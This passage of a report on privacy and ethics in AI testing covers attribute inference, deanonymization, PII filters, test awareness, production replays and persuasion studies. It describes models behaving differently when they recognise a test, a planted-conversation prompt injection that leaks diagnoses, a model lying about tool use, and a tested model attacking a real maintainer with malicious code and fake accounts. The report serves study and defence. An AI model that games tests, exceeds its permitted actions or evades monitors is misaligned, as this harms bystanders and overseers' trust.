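Staab and colleagues did not publish the profiles. They released 525 invented examples instead, and the examples in their paper are also invented. This protection was incomplete, because they gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google access to all their data before publication. Without the profiles, other researchers can't check the labels or test newer models on the same people.

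One test of whether a chatbot could coax personal details out of its users involved no real people. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had invented profiles and instructions not to reveal the details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed the users' location, age and sex correctly 59% of the time. This shows that such a chatbot is feasible, but GPT-4 playing a user may reveal more or less than a real person would.

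### Replacing them with invented users

The 525 examples weren't realistic enough to replace the real comments, so some of the same researchers built a larger substitute called SynthPAI. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 300 people, each with the same eight kinds of facts and a writing style. Language models playing these people then argued with one another in 103 discussion threads. This produced 7,823 comments, and a person reviewed all of them. When 40 people tried to tell these comments from real ones, they were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing.

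SynthPAI was somewhat harder than the real data. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on average, but the order of the models stayed the same. GPT-4 still came first, with 76%. Its results for each fact were:

| Fact | Real profiles | Invented profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| Birthplace | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% |
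| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% |

The five facts that were easiest to guess about real people were harder to guess about the invented people in SynthPAI, while the other three were easier. Testing on SynthPAI therefore makes the differences in risk between these facts look smaller than they are.

Yukhymenko and colleagues say a major reason for the lower scores is that real people occasionally state their age or location outright, whereas the invented users were told not to. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that the invented users also post less often than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts. Another possible problem is that GPT-4 invented the users. It may have given a nurse from Ohio the habits it associates with nurses from Ohio, which would then be easy for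 GPT-4 to recognise.

SynthPAI works well for comparing models or testing a tool that removes personal details. Tests on it reproduced the finding that GPT-4 can still guess about half of people's locations after the Microsoft tool has removed them. Its answer key is also better in one respect, because the tester knows every invented person's true age and job. However, it can't show what share of real users someone could profile.

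### Linking accounts to real names

Enough facts about someone might together identify her, even if each one, such as her being a nurse in Melbourne, does not. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could name the people who wrote anonymous posts. This test is difficult to run ethically because the researchers need to know who wrote the posts, and finding out would expose people who wanted to stay anonymous.

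The researchers mostly avoided this problem in two ways. First, they used people who had openly identified themselves, such as users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who link to their LinkedIn page in their profile. The researchers removed the link, the name and other direct identifiers, then tested whether an AI system could recover the connection. Second, they split one Reddit user's posts into two halves, treated the halves as separate accounts, and tested whether the system could match them. With this second method, they knew the right answer without learning anyone's name.

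In the most realistic of the Hacker News tests, an AI agent with web search tried to name 338 people. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess for the rest. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was therefore 90%. Running the agent cost $1 to $4 per person.

Larger tests used fixed lists of candidates. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the system matched 45.1% of the people at 99% precision. An older method that compares lists of facts, such as employers and cities, matched 0.1%. When the researchers split Reddit users' comments by date, with a year's gap between the halves, the system matched about a third of users at 99% precision. Matching people only by the films they discussed was much harder. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those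 who had mentioned ten or more.

#### How far the numbers carry over

People who link to their LinkedIn page probably reveal more in their posts than people trying to hide, even after someone removes the link. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a main account and a secret one do. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say their tests may overstate how many people an attacker could find. They argue that precision should be less affected, because a cautious system can decline to guess when it has little evidence.

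That depends on how many of the people are on the list at all. In the main tests, everyone was. Suppose a system correctly identifies 45% of the people who are on the list and names the wrong person for 0.5% of them. For people who aren't on the list, it wrongly names somebody 1% of the time. For 1,000 people, the results would be:

| People who are on the list | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
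| 1,000 | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 9.95 | 31% |

An attacker can raise the precision again by guessing only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a system could find about 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision. The wrong guesses matter too, since each one attributes posts to somebody who didn't write them.

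#### When there is no answer key

One of the tests did involve people who expected anonymity. In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Another researcher had already identified six of them when Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the transcripts of 33 who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11. They compared each transcript with the named scientist's public record and judged nine of the names correct.

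This is the study's most direct evidence of a real threat, but also the least certain, because no answer key existed. To check a match, the researchers had to look up the person it named, so they had to complete the identification to measure it. They justify the test partly by the earlier identifications, but that argument is weak for scientists nobody had named before. Contacting the scientists first, or asking Anthropic to check the names and return only a total, would have been kinder and more accurate.

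The university's ethics board approved the study. The researchers named nobody and withheld their code, exact prompts and processed data. Outsiders will therefore find the results hard to reproduce, but if the code were released, someone could use it on real people the same day.

### Real details in red-teaming transcripts

Red-teamers who try to make a chatbot reveal someone's address create a record of its output. That record can contain personal details about the person the tester named, the tester, or a stranger whose data the model memorised. A model can also generate a made-up phone number that happens to belong to a real person.

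*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 paid workers. In a cluster of 916 attacks, about 2% of the total, workers tried to get personal information. Anthropic had told the workers not to include their own details and warned them that it might publish the transcripts. The conversations still contained addresses, phone numbers, and passport and social security numbers, some typed by the workers and some produced by the models.

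Before publishing the transcripts, Anthropic searched them with a regular expression, a rule that finds text in a given format, for details such as US addresses, email addresses, dates of birth, card numbers and phone numbers, including phone numbers typed with letters that look like digits. Staff reviewed a sample of the matches. They found that at least one address didn't exist, but couldn't tell whether a social security number was real, so they removed all the matches. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that some personal details may remain.

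That is likely, because the rule didn't look for names, and the part that searched for US states would have missed a British address. No rule of this kind can recognise a description such as "the only female dentist in" a small town.

### How well filters work

Newer filters, such as OpenAI's freely downloadable Privacy Filter, use language models that take the surrounding words into account. These filters catch more than fixed rules do, but it is hard to say how much more.

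People disagree about what a filter for personal information should catch. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two public test sets using a single set of definitions. One set had originally labelled a code as a "passport number", although the sentence containing it said only not to forget to bring it. For five kinds of identifier, 59% to 86% of the marked examples counted only under the original labels. The same filter could therefore score poorly or very well depending on which labels the tester used.

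A filter with a high overall score can still fail badly on particular types of personal information, according to *REDACT* (2026), a test covering 51 types in 25 languages. For example, a filter that catches every email address but misses most diagnoses might score well if the test contains many more email addresses than diagnoses.

The Reddit and interview studies showed that finding identifiers is not enough to protect someone's identity, so *RAT-Bench* (2026) measures whether someone could still identify the person after the text is filtered. It filters invented texts based on US population statistics, then has a language model infer what it can from the remaining text. Even the best filters were far from perfect, especially when the texts contained identifiers written in unusual ways or indirect clues to the person's identity. Filters based on language models offered the best balance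 between privacy and usefulness, but they cost more to run.

A small failure rate also adds up when a transcript contains many personal details. If a filter catches 95% of them and its misses are independent, it will catch all the details in a transcript with ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). About 40% of such transcripts would still contain at least one personal detail.

WildChat is a large public dataset of real conversations whose users agreed to share them publicly. Its creators used software to remove names and email addresses, but *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that the published conversations still contained deeply personal disclosures, and its authors told the creators. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the creators then took steps to remove the remaining material, but anyone who had downloaded the earlier version could still have it.

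Testers should therefore keep real details out of transcripts where they can. An invented target is enough to test whether a chatbot will agree to help a stalker. Testers can use their own names or those of volunteers to test whether it can find a real address, and the person named can check the answer. The chatbot may still return details of someone with a similar name, as Grok did in Futurism's test, so a person should read these transcripts before anyone shares them, even if a filter has found no personal details.

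## Testing for deception and manipulation with real conversations and real people

Invented scenarios work less well for testing whether a model deceives people, because a model that recognises a test may behave honestly only during the test. Some AI companies therefore test new models on their users' real conversations. Testing for manipulation raises a further problem, because testers can only find out whether AI can change people's minds by trying it on people.

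### How often models recognise a test

In 2025 Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to identify the tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. On transcripts of models using tools to complete a task, the best model score was 0.95.

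*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The researchers chose up to five questions for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored higher than their predecessors. The 0.89 isn't directly comparable with Needham and colleagues' 0.83, because the transcripts and questions had changed.

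These studies show whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. Researchers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes one training run in which signs of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. A model may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

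### Replaying real conversations

In December 2025 three OpenAI researchers described "production evaluations", which use production conversations to test a model before its release. They removed the last reply from a real conversation and had another model write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, expanded this into a method of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave:

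1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use software to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade each reply for known kinds, and treat the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

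The models generally classified the replayed conversations as real. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. The format of the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions, often revealed that they were tests.

But a new last reply doesn't remove every clue. Li and colleagues found that, to every model they tested, conversations written by Claude models looked more real than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even after they regenerated the last nine messages. A company should therefore replay conversations with its own earlier models where it can.

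#### What users had agreed to

The OpenAI study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying information, and the researchers published only totals. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the conversations came only from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. The study also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

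Users could therefore refuse by changing a setting or opening a temporary chat, but the setting is on by default for personal accounts, so many of those included had probably never thought about it. Leaving a default setting on is much weaker consent than Sony obtained for its photographs. Relying on it is easier to defend when a test publishes only totals, but a conversation about an illness or an affair is still sensitive after software has removed the names. The company also needs a legal basis for re-using the conversations.

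#### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results. These are five of them, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
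| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method very accurately forecast a threefold increase in lying about tools, which would have been missed by assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. But it also forecast a fall in fabricated facts, emotional reliance and calculator hacking (using a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search), and all three rose. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were not significantly better than assuming no change.

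OpenAI's most impressive comparison is between its forecasts and its older tests, which were built from difficult prompts. In the 13 cases where a rate had changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 12 times and the older tests 7 times. All 13 cases concerned forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, because the older tests don't cover deception.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They think better engineering can fix many of these differences.

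Better engineering won't help if the grader is wrong. The same automated grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so if it misses half of all lies both times, the two rates will still match. People need to check a sample of its decisions, which means reading private conversations or finding users who consent.

Replays are also a poor way to find rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Because each replay stops after one reply, it can't show whether a model would gradually win a user's trust and then exploit it.

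Outside auditors can try the method on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts for OpenAI's models based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. That is accurate enough to spot large problems, but the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and people use chatbots differently now.

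### Studying conversations that nobody reads

A company may want to know what is happening in its users' conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or users. Another model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information before staff see anything.

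Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations into the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the final descriptions contained no private information. Clio has also found misuse that nobody could have spotted in a single conversation, including a network of automated accounts generating spam.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026 the company let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation nonprofit METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers never saw a conversation, and Anthropic could not veto findings it disliked. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the coding conversations came only from people who had opted in to having their data used to improve models. It mentions no such condition for the ordinary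 chats, though it says all three studies excluded business customers.

Since nobody reads the conversations, mistakes are hard to notice. The appendix warns that if a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong with all of them. A study of deception would have the same problem if it asked how the chatbot had misled each user, so the question should allow the answer "not at all". The outside groups practised on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad wording had spoiled the answers.

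#### An attack on the summaries

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed how an outsider might get private facts out of such a system. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knows the target's age, sex and one symptom, and plants conversations that mention these details so that Clio groups them with the target's. Hidden instructions in the planted conversations then tell the summarising model to reveal the target's diagnosis. This worked for up to 65% of targets, and the extracted diagnoses were almost always right. Clio's automated privacy check missed major leaks.

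Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results of the 2026 pilot, and in two weeks they failed to identify anyone. But they were asked to work from the published results, so they did not test an attack that uses planted conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because it samples conversations at random and reveals the sample's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers may know a study's details in advance, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker.

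Random sampling helps a lot against planted conversations. Suppose a study samples 1% of conversations and drops groups smaller than 50. An attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample has to plant about 4,900, and the target's conversation still has only a 1% chance of being sampled. If a small service analysed every conversation, 49 would be enough. A company with few users should therefore not assume that Anthropic's audit applies to its own system.

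### Using names to test a chatbot's fairness

OpenAI used a similar approach in a 2024 study of whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. It replayed real requests under different names and had GPT-4o compare the answers, so the researchers could find patterns without reading the private conversations. In one published example, a user asked for five projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT interpreted as early childhood education when the user had a woman's name and as electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's.

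The study found no overall difference in the quality of the answers. About 0.1% of cases showed a harmful stereotype, although the rate for some tasks was around 1% in older models. When OpenAI checked the automated grader against human raters, their ratings matched more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial ones, so the results on race are weaker evidence. Like tests with invented CVs, swapping names can't detect bias that depends on how people write.

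### Counting users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. In a given week, about 0.15% of users (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (about 1.2 million) seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. These counts are calculated from the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time.

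Estimates of something so rare are very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose that only 0.05% of users are really suicidal, and that the software detects 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else:

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1% × 99.95% ≈ 0.145%

The company would report roughly the same 0.15%, but the true number would be 400,000 people rather than 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in method could change its figures a lot. Expert judgement doesn't remove the uncertainty either, since clinicians grading ChatGPT's responses to such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

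To produce these totals, software has to decide whether each user seems suicidal, which creates new health data about people who never asked for an assessment. If the company stores that decision with the account, it has a list of people who may be mentally ill, many of them wrongly included. An insurer, an employer or an abusive partner could do great harm with it. To make an estimate, the company can add up the decisions and delete them immediately. Offering a user help during the conversation is a separate purpose, and it doesn't require a permanent label either.

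A company that doesn't count how often people in crisis use its product can't tell whether a new model makes things worse for them. OpenAI used the same categories to test an updated model and reported 65% to 80% fewer bad responses.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments arguing with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that persuade them. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and nobody told its members about the experiment.

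Some of the accounts used invented identities to make their arguments more convincing, including a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. In their instructions to that model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

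In a draft of the results, comments based on these profiles earned deltas 18% of the time, compared with 17% for comments written without a profile and about 3% for people's comments. Profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, therefore made almost no difference, and chance could easily explain the one-point gap. The comparison with people is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people and AI to posts. A delta also shows only that someone said they had changed their mind that day.

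The university's ethics committee had called the plan exceptionally challenging and given the researchers nonbinding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules. After the experiment ended, the researchers disclosed it to the forum's moderators, who told members in April 2025 and filed a complaint. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, promised stricter reviews, and said that the team had decided not to publish.

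The researchers argued that they could test persuasion realistically only on people who didn't know they were being tested. The moderators pointed to a less harmful design used by OpenAI, which had models write replies to old posts from the same forum and showed the replies to paid evaluators without posting anything.

### Persuasion trials with consent

Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger study in *Science* in December 2025. Almost 77,000 British adults agreed to take part in experiments where 19 models tried to change their views on 707 political issues. The researchers asked people how far they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation, and compared them with a control group. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one percentage point to the change in their views. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions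 made them up to 27% more persuasive, but the changes that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

This study had its participants' consent and still answered the Zurich team's question about profiling, far more convincingly than the Zurich team did. The researchers could also check the models' claims and follow up with participants a month later, which is difficult with strangers on a forum.

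#### What disclosure costs

Telling people that they are dealing with AI seems to make a test only slightly less realistic. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, which were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. Most people believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how persuasive the arguments were. Similarly, Boissin and colleagues found that a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

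People probably behave differently when they know they are in a study. A paid participant reads every message, whereas a Reddit user can scroll past, so trials could overstate how persuasive AI is in ordinary life. Trials could also understate the risk from a chatbot that someone has confided in for months, since most last only minutes.

If a test really depends on surprise, people can agree in advance to some concealment. The tester describes the general risks and tells them that the study will hide certain details until the end. What happens when the tester reveals those details matters a great deal.

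#### Debriefing

In a debriefing, the tester tells participants what the study hid from them and why, corrects any false claims, and lets them withdraw their data. Telling participants the truth may not be enough to correct a false belief. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people false scores on a task and then told them the scores were invented. Many still judged their own ability partly by the scores. A fuller debriefing, which explained how false impressions can persist, worked much better.

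A tester should ask people about their views again after the debriefing, and preferably some weeks later. Debriefing can't reach everyone, because thousands of people on a public forum may read a story told by an invented rape victim and never see the correction. It is safer to test persuasion on positions that are true, or that would do little harm if people kept believing them.

### When a test reaches someone outside it

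Models being tested can also deceive or attack people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking challenge and internet access, without some of their usual safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that nine of the ten were among 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5.

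In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the maintainer were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary that the model used to keep track of its work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, with software imitating the internet.

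The extra information did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, with about four additions it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut attacks to 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

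The replays were themselves simulations, so Mythos 5 might have attacked because it recognised this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason. But the original maintainer was real, and many of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking otherwise were bad. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers have such files.

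Six of the seven models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected its behaviour was being tested. Its good result is therefore weaker evidence about what it would do outside a test.

#### Protecting bystanders

Testers have to make it impossible for a model to reach anyone outside the test, because telling it who is real isn't enough to protect bystanders. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. In OpenAI's replays of coding work, another model imitates the results of each command, so an unreleased model can't damage a live system. With enough background information, the imitation was so good that a model trying to tell it from real results did no better than chance.

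The isolation itself needs testing. Anthropic reports four other incidents in which someone had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Before they start, testers should try to reach an outside address from the test system and block any connection that succeeds.

They should also monitor what leaves the system. AISI's security team discovered its incident through unusual data transfers and contained it within about an hour. A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning may not be enough. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident, which Anthropic investigated, Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound justified.

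After an incident, the transcripts contain information about real people who never agreed to take part. AISI and Anthropic let only a few researchers see the full versions and gave a larger group redacted copies. Before the first run, a tester should decide who will contact any bystanders, how quickly, and what help to offer them.

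## Storing, sharing and deleting the data

It is best for testers to decide five things before they collect sensitive data: who may see the records, where to analyse them, how long to keep them, what to publish, and who can check the result. If they decide later, they will have to track down every copy that someone made in the meantime.

### Who may see the records, and where

The tester should be able to name the task each person needs access for. For example, someone who calculates rejection rates needs ethnicities and outcomes but not names. Someone who judges whether a chatbot helped a suicidal user has to read the conversation but doesn't need the user's account details. A common failure is that people keep their access after finishing the task. The signs are working logins for people who have left the project and access log entries that don't match any planned analysis.

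It is usually safer to run the analyst's code where the data is stored than to send the data to the analyst. The usual failure is that someone makes a stray copy, for example by exporting a spreadsheet to a laptop to draw a chart or pasting a long transcript into a commercial chatbot to summarise it. A results file that contains rows about individuals is a sign that people are making such copies.

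Test data can also end up in training data. An engineer might try to fix a failure by training the next model on the conversations where the last one failed. That uses people's data for a new purpose, and it spoils the test because the model may have memorised the right answers. A sign of this is that the model scores much better on the old test set than on new questions of the same kind. Testers can also put a unique string, called a canary, in the test file and check whether later models can reproduce it.

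### Protecting the people who have to look

Someone often has to look at the worst material, and this can harm them. The best evidence of the harm comes from content moderators, who do similar work for social networks. In a survey of moderators by Spence and colleagues (2024), more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators who said the work had traumatised them. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, but they were suing over their work, so the diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

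The most reliable protection is to show reviewers less of the material. If a model has produced 10,000 outputs, reviewing a random sample of about 1,000 is enough to estimate the failure rate to within 3 percentage points. Software can also group near-identical images so that a reviewer judges each group only once.

Changing how the material looks also helps reviewers. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) blurred images and let reviewers reveal parts of them, which reduced the emotional impact without making the reviewers slower or less accurate. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) tested similar changes with people doing real review work. Showing images in greyscale improved the reviewers' mood, but the reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. Neither study shows that these measures prevent lasting trauma.

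Testers should also limit the hours anyone spends on such material, let reviewers stop without losing pay, and offer counselling that the employer can't monitor. Contractors need these protections as much as staff do. Rising resignations or falling accuracy during a shift suggest that the protections aren't working.

### Deleting records without losing the evidence

A deletion plan needs a date, a person responsible and a final check, because people often delete the main file and forget the backups, screenshots and graders' notes. After the deletion date, someone should search all of these for a few records that were in the file, and count the deletion as failed if any turn up.

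Deleting the data protects the people it describes, but it also stops anyone from finding some mistakes in the analysis. The New York employer's tool recommended 2,000 of 4,000 majority applicants and 900 of 2,000 minority applicants. If the employer keeps only those four numbers, others can recompute the gap of 5 percentage points and its margin of error of about 2.7 points, but they can't check whether the tool recommended older women least often or whether a faulty import recorded the wrong ethnicity for 300 applicants.

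There are several partial answers:

| What the tester does | What others can still check | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the code and an invented data file | Whether the calculation works | Whether the real records were right |
| Keeps totals for each group | The published rates and margins of error | New groupings, or mislabelled people |
| Has a second analyst repeat the work before deletion | What the second analyst did and found | Questions that nobody had thought of by then |
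| Leaves a sealed copy with a custodian | Almost anything, until the custodian deletes it | Anything after that |

A custodian is an independent body, such as a university archive, that holds an encrypted copy of the data and opens it only for reasons agreed in advance, such as a formal complaint. The tester can publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so people can later check that the custodian's copy has not been altered.

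Thieves can still steal a sealed copy of the data, and courts can demand it. Sealed copies are also a poor fit for data used under Article 4a, which bars other parties from receiving the data and requires its deletion. A tester using such data should have a second authorised analyst inside the organisation repeat the work before the deletion deadline.

### When a court overrides a deletion promise

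OpenAI promised ChatGPT users that it would permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons. That exception became important after The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI. Other publishers brought similar cases, and the plaintiffs wanted users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work.

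In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to this. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

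Lightcap (2025) explains in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the affected customers included people with free and paid personal accounts, but not large businesses on the Enterprise plan or customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose messages OpenAI never stores. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and data from accounts that the Times had flagged. In October, OpenAI said that a small legal and security team could access the remaining data from April to September.

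#### Handing over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations, first asking for 1.4 billion and later for 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample of chats from personal accounts between December 2022 and November 2024. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants would have access, after OpenAI had removed identifying details. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. The publishers refused, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or even notified the users.

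According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. He reasoned in part that users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily, unlike people whose calls are secretly recorded (National Law Review, 2026). OpenAI then complied.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which the company had only recently discovered, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They may therefore contain more copied passages than the first sample.

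#### What the conversations can show

The 20 million chats amount to a very large test for memorisation. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a court filing in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or 1.2 per million conversations. But the law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample leaves out deleted and temporary chats. The publishers argue that people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall are especially likely to delete their chats. They also allege that OpenAI destroyed about a third of user conversations in the month after the Times sued, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026).

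If the publishers are right about who deletes chats, the effect could be large. Suppose that users deleted a quarter of all conversations, and that these contained copied articles ten times as often as the rest. The true rate would be:

0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.9 per million

That is more than three times the measured rate, though still low. Removing identifying details can also cause problems. According to Particle News' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the publishers complain that OpenAI's billions of redactions hid the names of newspapers and reporters and made the logs hard to search.

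The dispute continues. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026) in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. There is no sign yet of a ruling on that request. In September the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. He had yet to take up the question in mid-November, Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

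#### What testers should promise

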